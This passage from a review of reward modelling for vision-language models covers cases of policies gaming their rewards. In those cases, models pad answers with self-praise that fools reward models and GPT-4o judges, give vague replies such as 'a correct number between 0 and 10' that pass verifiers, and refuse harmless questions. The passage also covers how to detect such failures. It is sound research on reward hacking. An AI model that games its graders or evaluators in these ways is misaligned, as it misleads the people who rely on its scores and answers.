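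Clues like these don't carry over well to other datasets. The models trained and tested with images averaged 91.4% accuracy on their own datasets and 68.1% on the other two. The POVID model had the largest drop, from 100% on its own test pairs to 47.8% on those from RLHF-V. The amount of training data doesn't explain these drops, since a model trained on only 3,000 VLFeedback prompts averaged 78.8% on the other datasets, while the POVID model, trained on about 16,000 prompts, averaged 53.9%.

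To measure how far the models depended on text, Li and colleagues split each unfamiliar test set into pairs that a text-only reward model got right and pairs that it got wrong. The ordinary reward model was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the second group. This gap probably overstates the reliance on text, because some pairs are hard or mislabelled, and two models with the same backbone and training data would tend to fail on the same ones even if one used the image properly.

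A change to the training method provides better evidence. The researchers trained a text-only model alongside the ordinary one and weighted each pair's loss by

$$w = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}}{\mathcal{L} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is the text-only model's loss on the pair and $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary model's. If the text-only model does badly on a pair, with a loss of 2.0 against 0.5, the weight is 0.8. If it finds the pair easy, with a loss of 0.1 against 0.5, the weight is only 0.17. Accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar ones fell slightly, from 91.4% to 90.2%. This is what one would expect if text clues had been holding the models back.

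Zhang and colleagues got good results from reward models trained only on text preferences, but this doesn't show that the models ignored images. The models were given images in the test, and their backbone could already process them. They scored between 83.0% and 85.8% on visual question answering, where the two answers are often just different numbers or options. Doing that well from the text alone would be hard, so the models were probably using the images.

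The experiment therefore shows that a reward model can learn much of what it needs from text, such as what makes an answer helpful or safe. Multimodal preferences may still be necessary, since the text-trained models remained weak on hallucination. The researchers also kept the images in the test, so the experiment doesn't show that the benchmarks can be solved without them.

Some evidence also suggests that VLMs acting as judges handle text better than images. Tu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *VILBENCH*, had seven VLMs score several GPT-4o solutions to each mathematics problem and kept the highest-scoring one. Average accuracy rose from 58.9% to 62.2% on problems that depended mainly on the text, but fell from 51.0% to 49.0% on those that depended mainly on the image. The starting figures come from GPT-4o's single most probable solution, which is often more accurate than a randomly sampled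 one, so the fall may mean only that the judges didn't help with the visual problems.

### Rewards that don't require looking

Even a perfectly accurate reward can fail to teach a policy to use images if the policy can earn the reward without them. Two studies with verifiable rewards demonstrate this, but they can't show how learned reward models err, because they scored outputs with rules.

In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO on geometry problems with diagrams, rewarding correct answers in the right format. In some runs they replaced every training diagram with a plain gray image or left it out. They tested all the models with the real diagrams. Accuracy was 17.5% before training and rose by 23.8 points after training with real diagrams, 12.5 with gray images, and 13.7 with no images. Training without visual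 information therefore recovered more than half of the gain from real diagrams. For the 7-billion-parameter model, gray images recovered 78% of the gain (95% confidence interval 64% to 92%).

Learning to format answers doesn't explain this, because the share recovered was still slightly over half among problems where the original model already gave a usable answer. The trained models also needed the diagrams in the test, since no model gained more than 5 points without them. They apparently got better at solving problems about diagrams but not much better at reading the diagrams.

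To test perception more directly, Ye and colleagues made pairs of coordinate plots with the same question but different answers, and counted a pair as correct only if the model got both right. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer twice and scores zero. Ordinary geometry training with real diagrams improved accuracy at finding a named point and reading its coordinate by only 1.8 points, within the range the researchers had set in advance as no real change. In two longer runs that also trained the image encoder, accuracy on the geometry problems rose to about 44% and 45%, while accuracy on these plots fell from 45.5% to about 41%.

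The outcome was very different when the task required the model to look at the image. The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model on plots with questions such as "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" On new plots with more points than any in training, accuracy rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. Training for 30 steps on gray images produced almost none of the improvement that 30 steps on real images did. The algorithm was the same and the reward again depended on correctness and format, so the difference came from what the task required.

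A learned reward model that judges descriptions mainly by their text would probably create the same problem as the geometry task, because a policy could raise its score without getting better at reading photos. Neither study tests this. Paired images would also make a good test for reward models. The ranking of the same two descriptions should reverse between a photo of the kitchen table with a newspaper and one without. A scalar model that ignored the photo would give each description the same score both times, so it could rank them correctly for only one of the photos.

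In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, Xu (2026) studied a similar problem by training Qwen3-VL-8B with GRPO to answer questions about videos. At intervals during training, Xu shuffled the frames of test videos and measured how many answers stayed the same. The share was about 75% to 78% until step 16, then rose to about 91% by around step 24. A second run with a different random seed followed almost the same curve.

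Xu interprets the rise as the model ceasing to watch the video. That may be partly right, but the shuffled videos still contained every frame. By the end, 78% of answers to the five-option questions were both correct and unaffected by shuffling. The model could have found these answers from the wording alone, or by recognising something in a single frame, which requires looking at the video. A test with blank videos would help to distinguish these explanations. The results suggest that the model came to rely less on the order of events, but they come from one model and one way of altering the videos.

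### Length, style and confidence

Longer answers often win in preference data, but not always. Li and colleagues found that the preferred answer was longer in 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs and 59.8% of VLFeedback pairs, but in only 31.5% of POVID pairs, probably because inserting hallucinations usually makes an answer longer. A reward model could therefore learn to favour long descriptions from one dataset and short ones from another.

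Length is only a small part of what text-only reward models pick up. Always choosing the longer answer would be right on about 68% of RLHF-V pairs, while the text-only model was right on 85.5%. When the researchers balanced the test sets so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, the text-only models' accuracy fell only slightly. Correcting for length alone would leave most of the other text clues in place.

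Dividing scores by the logarithm of the answer's length, which Zhang and colleagues tried without success, is also an awkward correction because it lowers positive scores but raises negative ones. If a 20-token answer and a 100-token answer both start with a score of 2, the shorter one ends up higher, at 0.66 against 0.43. If both start at −2, the longer one ends up higher. Bradley–Terry training doesn't determine where zero falls on the scale, so the lack of improvement isn't good evidence that length bias is absent or harmless.

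The general preference category of Multimodal RewardBench helps isolate style because the two answers in each pair are either both correct or both incorrect, and differ mostly in how well people like them. Yasunaga and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-11B did nearly as well as GPT-4o in this category, at 65.8% against 69.0%. It was far behind on knowledge questions, at 55.5% against 72.0%, and scored 50.6% on mathematics. A small model can apparently learn which answers people like without being able to tell which are right. A policy trained on rewards from such a model would get a clearer signal about presentation than about accuracy.

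On the bias questions, some judges strongly favoured a definite guess over "unclear". This shows a preference for answers that commit to a claim, but not necessarily for answers that sound confident. A test of tone would keep the claims in a description fixed and change only the wording, for example from "there seems to be a newspaper" to "there is clearly a newspaper".

### Does benchmark accuracy predict success in training?

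A reward model's accuracy on familiar data poorly predicts how well it chooses answers. Li and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question from InternVL2-8B, used each reward model to choose one, and had GPT-4o grade the chosen answers. This method involves no training, but like training, it favours whatever the reward model scores highly. The POVID model was 100% accurate on familiar pairs, yet using it lowered the LLaVA-Bench score from 73.3 to 69.6. The VLFeedback model was only 87.1% accurate on familiar pairs but raised the score from 73.3 to 80.5.

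Accuracy on unfamiliar data predicted how well a reward model chose answers better than accuracy on familiar data did. The VLFeedback model had the highest average accuracy on other datasets and chose the best answers on all three benchmarks in the experiment. The weighted training method, which improved accuracy only on unfamiliar data, led to better choices in all nine combinations of dataset and benchmark. However, the POVID model beat the RLHF-V model on one benchmark despite being less accurate on unfamiliar data.

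Zhang and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter policy separately with BaseReward and R1-Reward. BaseReward scores higher on VL-RewardBench and MM-RLHF-RewardBench, but R1-Reward leads by more than 9 points on Multimodal RewardBench. The policy trained with BaseReward had a higher win rate on WildVision (54.0% against 51.4%) and a higher score on LLaVA-Bench (84.0 against 82.7). Zhang and colleagues report that training with BaseReward gave better results on every benchmark, but the policy trained with R1-Reward was slightly ahead on MathVista (61.2% against 60.9%) and MMBench (78.1% against 78.0%).

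The reward model that worked better for conversation scored higher on two of the three reward benchmarks, and the other model scored higher on the third. R1-Reward's largest leads over BaseReward on that third benchmark are in coding and safety, which the policy tests hardly covered. A reward benchmark is more likely to be useful if its categories match what the developer wants to improve. The choice of benchmark can also reverse a ranking. In tests by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5 was far better than their own reward model at choosing people's favourite of four image answers, but it scored lower on Multimodal RewardBench, at 64.6% against 73.2%.

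Even a reward model that is accurate in the relevant category may not improve the policy much. BaseReward is very accurate on hallucination pairs, but training with it raised the policy's score on a hallucination benchmark only from 43.1 to 45.4. Training with an exact-match rule, which checks only the final answer, raised it to 46.3. Zhou and colleagues found that giving their reward model written principles improved its accuracy on familiar pairs but made the trained policy worse.

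Such mismatches arise partly because a benchmark uses a fixed set of answers, mostly from other models, and counts every pair equally. In GRPO, the reward model instead has to rank several answers from the same policy, and these may differ only in small details.

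## What has happened when models exploited their reward model?

After training against a reward model, one VLM answered every question with exclamation marks, another hallucinated more, and a third filled its answers with praise for itself. Researchers have published only a few such cases, and in some of them training may have broken down without the policy exploiting the reward model.

### The curve from text models

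Research on text models provides a pattern to compare these cases with. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) tracked the quality of a policy's answers as training raised the reward. Paying people to grade answers throughout training would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced human judges. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They trained policies against the proxies and scored the answers with both the proxies and the gold model.

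The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the gold score well:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$$

Here $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{init}}$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Quality peaks at $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. The gain falls to zero at $\log d = \alpha/\beta$, where $d$ is about 2.7 times its value at the peak and the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value there. So if quality peaks at a KL divergence of 10, a policy at 74 is no better than it was before training, even though its proxy score has kept rising. The decline is slow at first, and at a divergence of 20 the policy would still have about 92% of its best gain.

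Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. A higher proxy score then still means a higher gold score on average, though the gain is smaller. If the noise and the gold scores have equal variance, each extra point of proxy score corresponds to an average gain of half a point in gold score. A fall in the gold score requires another kind of error. For example, the proxy may overrate outputs that the policy produces only after training has moved it some distance from its starting point.

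Larger proxies and more preference data led to higher gold scores, but a KL penalty did not. At any distance from the starting model, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

No one seems to have published such a curve for a VLM trained against a learned reward model. Producing one would require scoring many checkpoints of one run with a trusted second measure. Yao and colleagues compared proxy rewards with judgments from a much larger VLM, but they wrote most of those rewards by hand. For learned rewards, the evidence is mainly scores from before and after training. These can show a failure, but not when it began or whether the policy was better halfway through.

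### Four runs against a scalar reward model

Yang and colleagues trained Molmo2-4B against their scalar reward model four times and describe the results in an appendix. The table lists these runs, with the multi-response run for comparison.

| Reward model | Weights trained | Learning rate | KL coefficient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | LoRA, rank 32 | 0.000005 | 0.02 | Stable, WildVision 55.8% |
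| Scalar | LoRA, rank 64 | 0.000005 | 0.02 | Only exclamation marks, VQAv2 near 0% |
| Scalar | Whole language model | 0.000005 | 0.02 | Hallucination rate 52.1% |
| Scalar | Whole language model | 0.000001 | 0.5 | Hallucination rate 38.5%, WildVision 53.4% |
| Multi-response | Whole language model | 0.00001 | 0.05 | Stable, WildVision 60.2% |

After the run with rank-64 LoRA, the model repeated exclamation marks on every input, and its accuracy on VQAv2, a test of short questions about photos, fell from 86.7% to about zero. The rank sets the size of the matrices that LoRA adds, so this run trained twice as many added weights as the stable LoRA run. The other listed settings were the same.

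Yang and colleagues class this collapse as reward hacking, and they may be right. A reward model learns from answers that look nothing like a row of exclamation marks, so it could well give one a high score. But a technical fault can produce the same output. In the vocabularies of many language models, the exclamation mark is token number 0, and software often outputs token 0 repeatedly once an invalid number has entered its calculations. If the exclamation marks scored badly, the policy wasn't exploiting the reward model, but Yang and colleagues give no reward figures for this run.

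Training the whole language model with the same learning rate and KL coefficient led to a subtler failure. The policy still wrote real answers, but it hallucinated on 50 of the 96 MMHal questions, up from 38 before training. A plausible cause is that the reward model has a blind spot for extra detail. The size of the effect is uncertain. For example, if the judge's verdict changed on 30 questions, 21 for the worse and 9 for the better, the increase would be a little over two standard errors.

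For the last scalar run, the researchers cut the learning rate to a fifth and raised the KL coefficient 25-fold. The policy hallucinated on 37 questions, one fewer than the untrained model, and won on six fewer of the 500 WildVision prompts. Chance could easily account for both differences. Most likely, the policy barely changed, and these settings avoided the damage by preventing most of the learning. The researchers changed both settings at once, so we can't tell from this run which one mattered.

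### Are absolute scores to blame?

Yang and colleagues attribute the failures to the scalar model's absolute scores, and say the comparative scores of their multi-response model avoid the instability entirely. But GRPO uses only the differences between scores within a group, whichever model supplies them.

A narrower version of the explanation is more plausible, that scoring answers separately makes the small gaps between similar answers' scores less reliable. Wang and colleagues describe how GRPO's rescaling magnifies such gaps in models that generate images, and they report that switching to pairwise preferences gave a more stable signal. But the multi-response model's scores go through the same rescaling, and Yang and colleagues didn't measure whether its small gaps are more reliable.

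No scalar run shared the multi-response run's learning rate or KL coefficient. The multi-response run had a higher learning rate than any scalar run and still didn't fail, which counts in favour of joint scoring. But its KL coefficient was 2.5 times as high as in the two runs that failed, which weakens this evidence. GRPO puts both reward models' rewards on the same scale, so the higher coefficient meant that the penalty held the policy back more strongly.

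The scalar model may simply have been worse at judging answers. When both designs were trained on the same 73,000 samples, the scalar model was much less accurate on average, and the gap was especially wide on MM-RLHF-RewardBench (64.7% against 88.8%). A reward model that misjudges a third of such answer pairs has many errors a policy can exploit, whatever the format of its scores. A scalar model built on Qwen3-VL-4B also reached 88.8% on that benchmark, so scoring answers one at a time doesn't inherently make a model inaccurate. The paper doesn't specify whether the scalar model used for the four policy runs was trained on the 73,000 samples or the full dataset.

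Zhou and colleagues trained four policies against scalar reward models, once with GRPO and once with PPO, and all eight runs ended with ordinary benchmark scores, so scalar rewards don't generally ruin a policy. They used a learning rate of 0.000001, the same as in the cautious run by Yang and colleagues, so large updates may be part of why other runs failed.

The comparison also has only one multi-response run against four scalar runs. Even if half of all multi-response runs failed too, a single run would have a 50% chance of succeeding.

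### A policy that praised itself

Zhou and colleagues deliberately produced the clearest example of exploitation. They trained a generative reward model on the Align-Anything preferences, then trained a policy, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL, against it. Both stages lasted five epochs (passes through the training data) instead of the usual two.

The policy began to add long passages praising its own answers. In an invented example, it describes the oranges and the mug in the kitchen photo, then says that this description is accurate, complete and exactly what the user needs.

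This might work on a generative reward model because an answer that describes how well it meets the likely criteria already contains part of the comparison the model has to write. The model is instructed to list criteria, compare the answers against them, and then score each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4o, which judged the trained policy in the evaluation, tended to copy the praise into its own assessment.

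The table compares the policy's benchmark scores before training, after normal training and after over-training.

| Benchmark | Before | Two epochs | Five epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Bench | 81.3 | 103.6 | 113.3 |
| LLaVA-Bench-Wilder | 61.8 | 72.0 | 73.7 |
| MIA-Bench | 52.6 | 62.3 | 58.7 |
| MM-Vet | 60.3 | 63.9 | 58.5 |
| MM-Vet-v2 | 53.0 | 59.1 | 50.9 |

The over-trained policy got its best results on the two LLaVA benchmarks, which compare two answers. It did worse than before training on both versions of MM-Vet, probably because praise is less likely to help when the grader has a known answer to check against. It lost part of its earlier gain on MIA-Bench.

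The MM-Vet scores rise and then fall, like the gold score in the text experiments, while the LLaVA-Bench scores keep rising, like a proxy score. However, the two policies trained against different reward models, so their scores aren't points on the same curve. The experiment therefore can't show whether a normally trained reward model would also have rewarded self-praise if the policy had trained against it for longer.

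The researchers removed the praise by hand and had the answers judged again. The policy then scored below the normally trained one, which is the strongest evidence that the praise itself had raised the scores and that the answers underneath it had become worse.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that over-training weakened the reward model's ability to read text in images, so it relied on the policy's claims instead of checking them. They don't test this, and it can't be the full explanation, because the praise also worked on GPT-4o, which had not been over-trained. More generally, judge models probably give too much weight to any evaluation in the text, including one written by the model they are judging.

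They also considered whether self-praise could explain the gains in their main experiments. This is unlikely, because the normally trained policy improved on all five benchmarks and the examples they examined contained no self-praise.

### When one weak reward damages everything

Developers of larger systems train on many kinds of tasks at once, each with its own reward. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a report on two VLMs from Zhipu AI, describes a run in which weak rewards for some tasks seem to have made the model worse at others. These rewards came from verifiers (rules or language models that check the final answer against a known one), not from reward models trained on preferences.

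In this run, the developers had carefully tuned the verifier for science and mathematics, but not the ones for general single-image and multi-image questions. On single-image questions, the policy changed its outputs in ways that raised the reward but not its accuracy. On multi-image questions, it found shortcuts that repeatedly fooled the verifier. After step 150, the reward for science and mathematics stopped growing, although nothing was wrong with that verifier. Scores dropped sharply on MMMU (academic subjects), MathVista (mathematics) and AI2D (diagrams).

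The developers conclude that a weakness in the reward for a single skill can derail the whole run. This makes sense because all the tasks update the same parameters, so a habit learned on one kind of question can carry over to another. But their evidence is mostly that the decline in science and mathematics came after the policy had begun to exploit the other verifiers, and other changes during a long run could have contributed.

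Their examples from pilot experiments are more conclusive. After more than 500 training steps against a badly designed verifier, the policy answered a counting problem with "a correct number between 0 and 10" and a question about speed in relativity with "a velocity very close to the speed of light". Some of the language models that checked the answers accepted these. If the known answer is 7, the first reply doesn't contradict it, so a checker that looks only for contradictions will accept the reply. The word "correct" may also have helped, in the same way as self-praise.

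These examples suggest that when a language model checks responses against the right answer, and its instructions don't rule out vague responses, it is no harder to fool than a reward model that has only a photo and a description.

### Which signs reveal the problem?

The reward curve is the easiest thing to watch during training, but a single curve is nearly useless for detecting exploitation because it rises whether the model is improving or exploiting the reward. Comparing several curves can help. In the GLM run, the reward stalled on tasks with reliable verifiers while the policy was still exploiting the verifiers on other tasks.

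A training program can also easily record answer length. Self-praise and invented objects make answers longer, but exploitation can also make them shorter. *CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that captioning models trained against reward models or judge models may exploit them with captions that are too wordy or too brief, depending on the scorer's bias. *CapRL++* (2026) makes the same point about video captions. Both papers use this point to argue for their own alternative rewards, which gives the researchers some incentive to make the problem look serious.

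A steady answer length is weak evidence that a model isn't exploiting its reward model. The evasive answer "A correct number between 0 and 10" is about as short as an honest answer to a counting question. In the self-praise experiment, the program capped answers at 512 tokens and gave incomplete ones a reward of zero, which limited how much length could rise. A sudden rise or fall in length is a good reason to read the answers, but it can't show whether they have become worse.

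The hallucination rate revealed the failure in the scalar run that trained the whole language model, but it may miss other failures. A judge that follows the rules strictly could count a row of exclamation marks as free of hallucination, because they mention nothing that isn't in the photo. A test for invented objects may also miss self-praise, which makes claims about the answer rather than the image.

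Standard benchmarks with short, known answers immediately revealed the exclamation marks, and they also showed the decline in the GLM run. They are less suited to failures that appear only in long answers. A policy could still answer "blue" when asked the color of the mug but add a newspaper whenever it described the whole table. Yang and colleagues give no standard benchmark scores for the run with more hallucination, so it is unclear whether these tests would have detected the hallucination.

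Open-ended benchmarks scored by a judge cover long answers, but self-praise inflated their scores. Averaging over several benchmarks makes the problem worse by hiding losses on individual tests. In the self-praise experiment, the mean of the five scores was 61.8 before training, 72.2 after two epochs and 71.0 after five. A developer who looked only at the mean would see a large improvement followed by a slight dip, although the policy had fallen below its starting point on two of the five tests. Large gains on comparison-based benchmarks alongside losses on tests with known answers are a much clearer warning of reward exploitation.

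Anyone reading the answers would have noticed most of these failures within minutes, including the exclamation marks, the long passages of self-praise and the refusal to name a number. The increase in hallucination is harder to notice, because the reader has to check each answer against its image and the model was already making such errors before training. In a sample of 20 answers, the expected number with a hallucination would rise only from about 8 to about 10. Detecting a change of that size requires counting hallucinations across a much larger set of questions, on the same images before and after training.

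## What makes exploitation more or less likely?

The runs that failed against learned reward models differed in several settings at once, so it is hard to tell from them what caused the failures. The best-controlled comparison for VLMs is *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, in which Yao and colleagues varied the reward, the questions, the learning algorithm and the size of the policy. Their training rewards were mostly hand-written rules with known flaws, so the results show what reinforcement learning does with a flawed reward, but not how often learned reward models are flawed.

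### Three rewards for answering or refusing

The policies were versions of Qwen3-VL with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Each prompt was an image with a question, and the policy had to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. The researchers first fine-tuned each model on 2,439 example responses, then trained it with GRPO on 649 prompts for five epochs, with eight rollouts per prompt and a KL coefficient of 0.04. The main test had 320 questions, 239 of them harmless.

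The outcome-only reward checks for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and compares the result with the question's risk label. On a risky question, refusing earns 3 points and answering loses 3. On a harmless one, answering earns 1.5 and refusing loses 1.5. The answer-aware reward gives smaller rewards and penalties for this choice and adds up to 3 points for using the same words as a reference answer. The evidence-aware reward also adds points for naming things in the image and deducts points for words that appear neither in the reference nor in a list of the image's contents. All three rewards deduct 0.01 points per word and add 0.1 to any response longer than five words.

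The outcome-only reward encourages refusal only when the policy is unsure whether a question is risky, although Yao and colleagues say it does so systematically. Answering a harmless question scores 3 points more than refusing it, and refusing a risky one scores 6 points more than answering it. If the policy estimates the probability of risk at $p$, refusing has the higher expected reward when $6p > 3(1-p)$, or $p > 1/3$. About 36% of the training prompts were risky, so a policy that couldn't tell them from harmless ones would score slightly higher by refusing everything.

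Another flaw of the outcome-only reward is that it never checks what an answer says. A useless six-word answer to a harmless question earns 1.54 points, while a helpful 100-word answer earns only 0.60 because the reward deducts points for length. The answer-aware reward reverses this order, giving the short answer 1.14 if it contains 4% of the reference's words and the long one 1.72 if it contains half.

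### Measuring the failures

A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, acted as the judge, which the paper calls the oracle. It received the image, the question, the risk label, a reference response and the policy's response. Under its instructions, hacking included refusing a harmless question, ignoring the image or falling back on a stock phrase. The reward hacking rate is the share of all test responses that the judge classified as hacking.

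The newly rewarded failure rate is the share of hacking responses among those that earn a higher training reward than the starting model's response to the same question. Suppose the trained model answers 100 questions and the judge classes 40 of its responses as hacking, for a reward hacking rate of 40%. If the reward rose on 50 of the questions and 25 of those responses are hacking, the newly rewarded failure rate is 50%. Because this is higher than 40%, the gains in reward fall disproportionately on hacking responses.

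With the outcome-only and answer-aware rewards, the newly rewarded failure rate was the higher of the two rates at both 2B and 32B. Yao and colleagues conclude that training actively creates failures, but their measure doesn't account for whether the starting model's response was just as bad. If training only shortens a bad response by one word, the response gains 0.01 points and counts as newly rewarded.

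The reward formula also limits which failures can explain the higher rate. Refusing a harmless question instead of answering it lowers the reward by 3 points, and a policy limited to 256 tokens can't shorten its response enough to make up for that. These needless refusals, which the paper emphasises, therefore almost never count as newly rewarded under the outcome-only reward. The cases that do count are more likely to be short, empty answers, or refusals of risky questions in stock wording that the judge found too generic.

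### Better rewards and larger models

The table shows the results on clearly harmless or clearly risky questions. The hacking and "worse" rows are percentages of test responses. The last row is the average change from the starting model in the judge's score, on a ten-point scale.

| Measure | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, outcome-only reward | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| Hacking, answer-aware reward | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
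| Hacking, evidence-aware reward | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |
| Worse than before, answer-aware reward | 40.0 | 35.3 | 41.7 | 26.4 |
| Change in score, answer-aware reward | +0.21 | +0.48 | +0.01 | +0.22 |

The answer-aware reward led to less hacking than the outcome-only reward at every size. The word matching is probably the reason, because the incentive to refuse hardly changed. Without the word matching, the chance of risk above which refusing has the higher expected reward rose only from 33% to 36%. The judge also reads a reference response, probably written by the same model as the training references, so some of the improvement may come from the policy learning to write like the references.

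Larger policies exploited the reward less, but under the outcome-only reward nearly all of the improvement came by 8B, and the 8B and 32B models differed by only two or three responses. Larger models plausibly do better because they can better tell harmless questions from risky ones, so they can earn the reward without exploiting it and gain less by refusing when in doubt.

The quality scores are less encouraging. With the outcome-only reward, the 32B policy gave a worse response than its starting model on 54.9% of questions, and its average score fell by 0.64 points. The judge classed only 18.3% of the policy's responses as hacking, so at least 36.6% were worse but not classed as hacking. The deduction for length may have made many of these less informative. With the answer-aware reward, the 32B policy's average score rose, but 26.4% of its responses were worse than the starting model's.

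The 26.4% figure is hard to interpret on its own, because a judge that randomly gave slightly different scores to equally good responses would rate about half of the trained model's responses as worse. The judge's prompt also identifies the trained model's response and always puts it second, which could bias the scores in either direction. Such a bias would probably affect all the rewards similarly, so comparisons between rewards are more trustworthy than the absolute figures.

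Larger policies were not less prone to exploitation in a comparable experiment with text models. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical questions, each with a rubric listing the criteria for a good answer. A language model, the verifier, checked which criteria an answer met. At regular intervals, the researchers measured the share of newly credited criteria that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With a weak verifier, this share began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, whether the policy had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters.

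The two findings are compatible because Yao and colleagues measured bad responses as a share of all responses, while Mahmoud and colleagues measured undeserved credits as a share of new credits. A larger model may make fewer mistakes overall while training still reinforces the verifier's errors at the same rate.

### Ambiguous questions

Hacking became more common in a second set of runs, for which Yao and colleagues added to both the training and test sets questions that were neither clearly harmless nor clearly risky. For the 2B model, the hacking rate rose from 42.6% to 48.1% with the outcome-only reward, from 25.5% to 30.6% with the answer-aware reward, and from 27.7% to 36.7% with the evidence-aware reward. For the 32B model, the rate with the answer-aware reward rose from 11.9% to 15.8%.

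The paper attributes the increase to badly designed rewards, not to the difficulty of the questions. The outcome-only reward has an obvious flaw because it gives 2 points for refusing an ambiguous question and only 0.5 for answering it, even though the reference responses answer with a short safety note.

The answer-aware reward doesn't have this flaw, because it gives a higher reward for answering ambiguous questions. Yet the 2B model's hacking rate still rose by 5.1 points with it, almost as much as the 5.5 points with the outcome-only reward. So difficulty probably matters too, or else the judge is stricter on such questions.

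It is also unclear whether training on ambiguous prompts changed the policy's behaviour on clear ones. If the outcome-only rate on clear questions stayed at 42.6%, a rate of about 58% on the 182 ambiguous test questions would explain the whole rise. Separate rates for clear and ambiguous questions would settle this.

### Does the learning algorithm matter?

Yao and colleagues compared algorithms using an extremely flawed reward. The exact sentence "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request" earned 5 points, whatever the question. Other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot" earned 1 point, and everything else lost 1. Responses longer than 15 words lost more.

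They tested GRPO against two alternatives. RLOO compares each rollout's reward with the average of the others in its group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that usually lets token probabilities rise further than they can fall in one step, skips prompts whose rollouts all get the same reward, and gives every token equal weight.

GRPO's hacking rate was between 48% and 53% at the three model sizes tested, while RLOO's was between 67% and 68%. DAPO's rate was lower in larger models, falling from 67.2% at 2B to 48.5% at 4B and 45.5% at 8B. Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO when developers are unsure of the reward.

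These rates may measure only how quickly each algorithm learned to give the sentence. Under this reward, the best policy gives the sentence every time, whichever algorithm trains it. That answer is right on risky questions, so the policy's hacking rate would level off at roughly the share of harmless questions in the test. RLOO's nearly constant rate, and DAPO's at 2B, appear to have reached that ceiling. GRPO learned most slowly at 2B, and all runs stopped after two epochs, so its policies might have reached the same rate with more training. A fairer test would compare the algorithms at the same reward or the same distance from the starting model.

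GRPO is slower because of how it scales rewards. Suppose one of eight rollouts is the exact sentence and scores 5, while the others score −1. RLOO gives the sentence an advantage of 6, while GRPO divides by the standard deviation and gives it 2.65. But this division also magnifies tiny gaps between scores, so GRPO could be more vulnerable than RLOO when a learned reward model gives similar answers nearly equal scores.

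Two studies of text models also found GRPO less stable than DAPO. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that GRPO with a small KL penalty produced ever shorter answers to reasoning problems, sometimes with no reasoning at all, and that DAPO's equal weighting of tokens reduced this shortening. In *ProRetrieval* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model learned to write search programs. On shopping data, GRPO peaked at 0.809 by step 300, began to decline after step 550 and had dropped sharply by step 1,200, while DAPO reached 0.808 and stayed stable. Both algorithms were stable on email data.

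The reason DAPO did better is uncertain. *ProRetrieval* credits DAPO's asymmetric clipping, which it says limits increases in probability, but DAPO's higher upper limit allows larger increases. Yao and colleagues also credit the clipping, although their appendix lists only one clipping value for DAPO rather than separate lower and upper limits. The evidence doesn't support a general ranking of the algorithms.

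### Checking the image

The evidence-aware reward was meant to stop policies from inventing visual details. A large model listed about 19 things in each training image, and the reward checked responses for words from the list. Hacking was more common with this reward than with the answer-aware reward at every size, by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points. Each difference is only 7 to 11 responses out of 320, so no single comparison is convincing, but all four are in the same direction.

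Word matching is a poor check of whether an answer uses the image properly. For a kitchen photo, a policy could earn points by adding "orange", "mug" and "table" to a refusal. The deduction for unlisted words also penalises accurate words that the list omits, which encourages the policy to stick to words that are likely to be listed.

In a separate experiment on questions about charts, Yao and colleagues replaced the word matching with a VLM that judged whether each response was grounded in the image. The hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that a reliable visual check helps and an unreliable one does harm.

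This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reliability. The word matching was tested on safety questions and the VLM on charts, where hacking was already much rarer. Qwen3-VL-235B also both provided the visual reward in training and judged the final results, so the policy may only have learned to produce answers that this model scores highly. A proper comparison would use both checks on the same task, with a different model judging the results.

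Mahmoud and colleagues ran such a comparison for text, training a 7-billion-parameter policy with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier and keeping all other settings the same. With the weak verifier, the share of new credits that the panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong verifier kept improving.

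This is much better evidence that a verifier's accuracy matters, although neither verifier had to process images. The stronger verifier made the same kinds of mistakes, but about a seventh as many. It often credited answers that met only one part of a two-part criterion.

### Which errors does training amplify?

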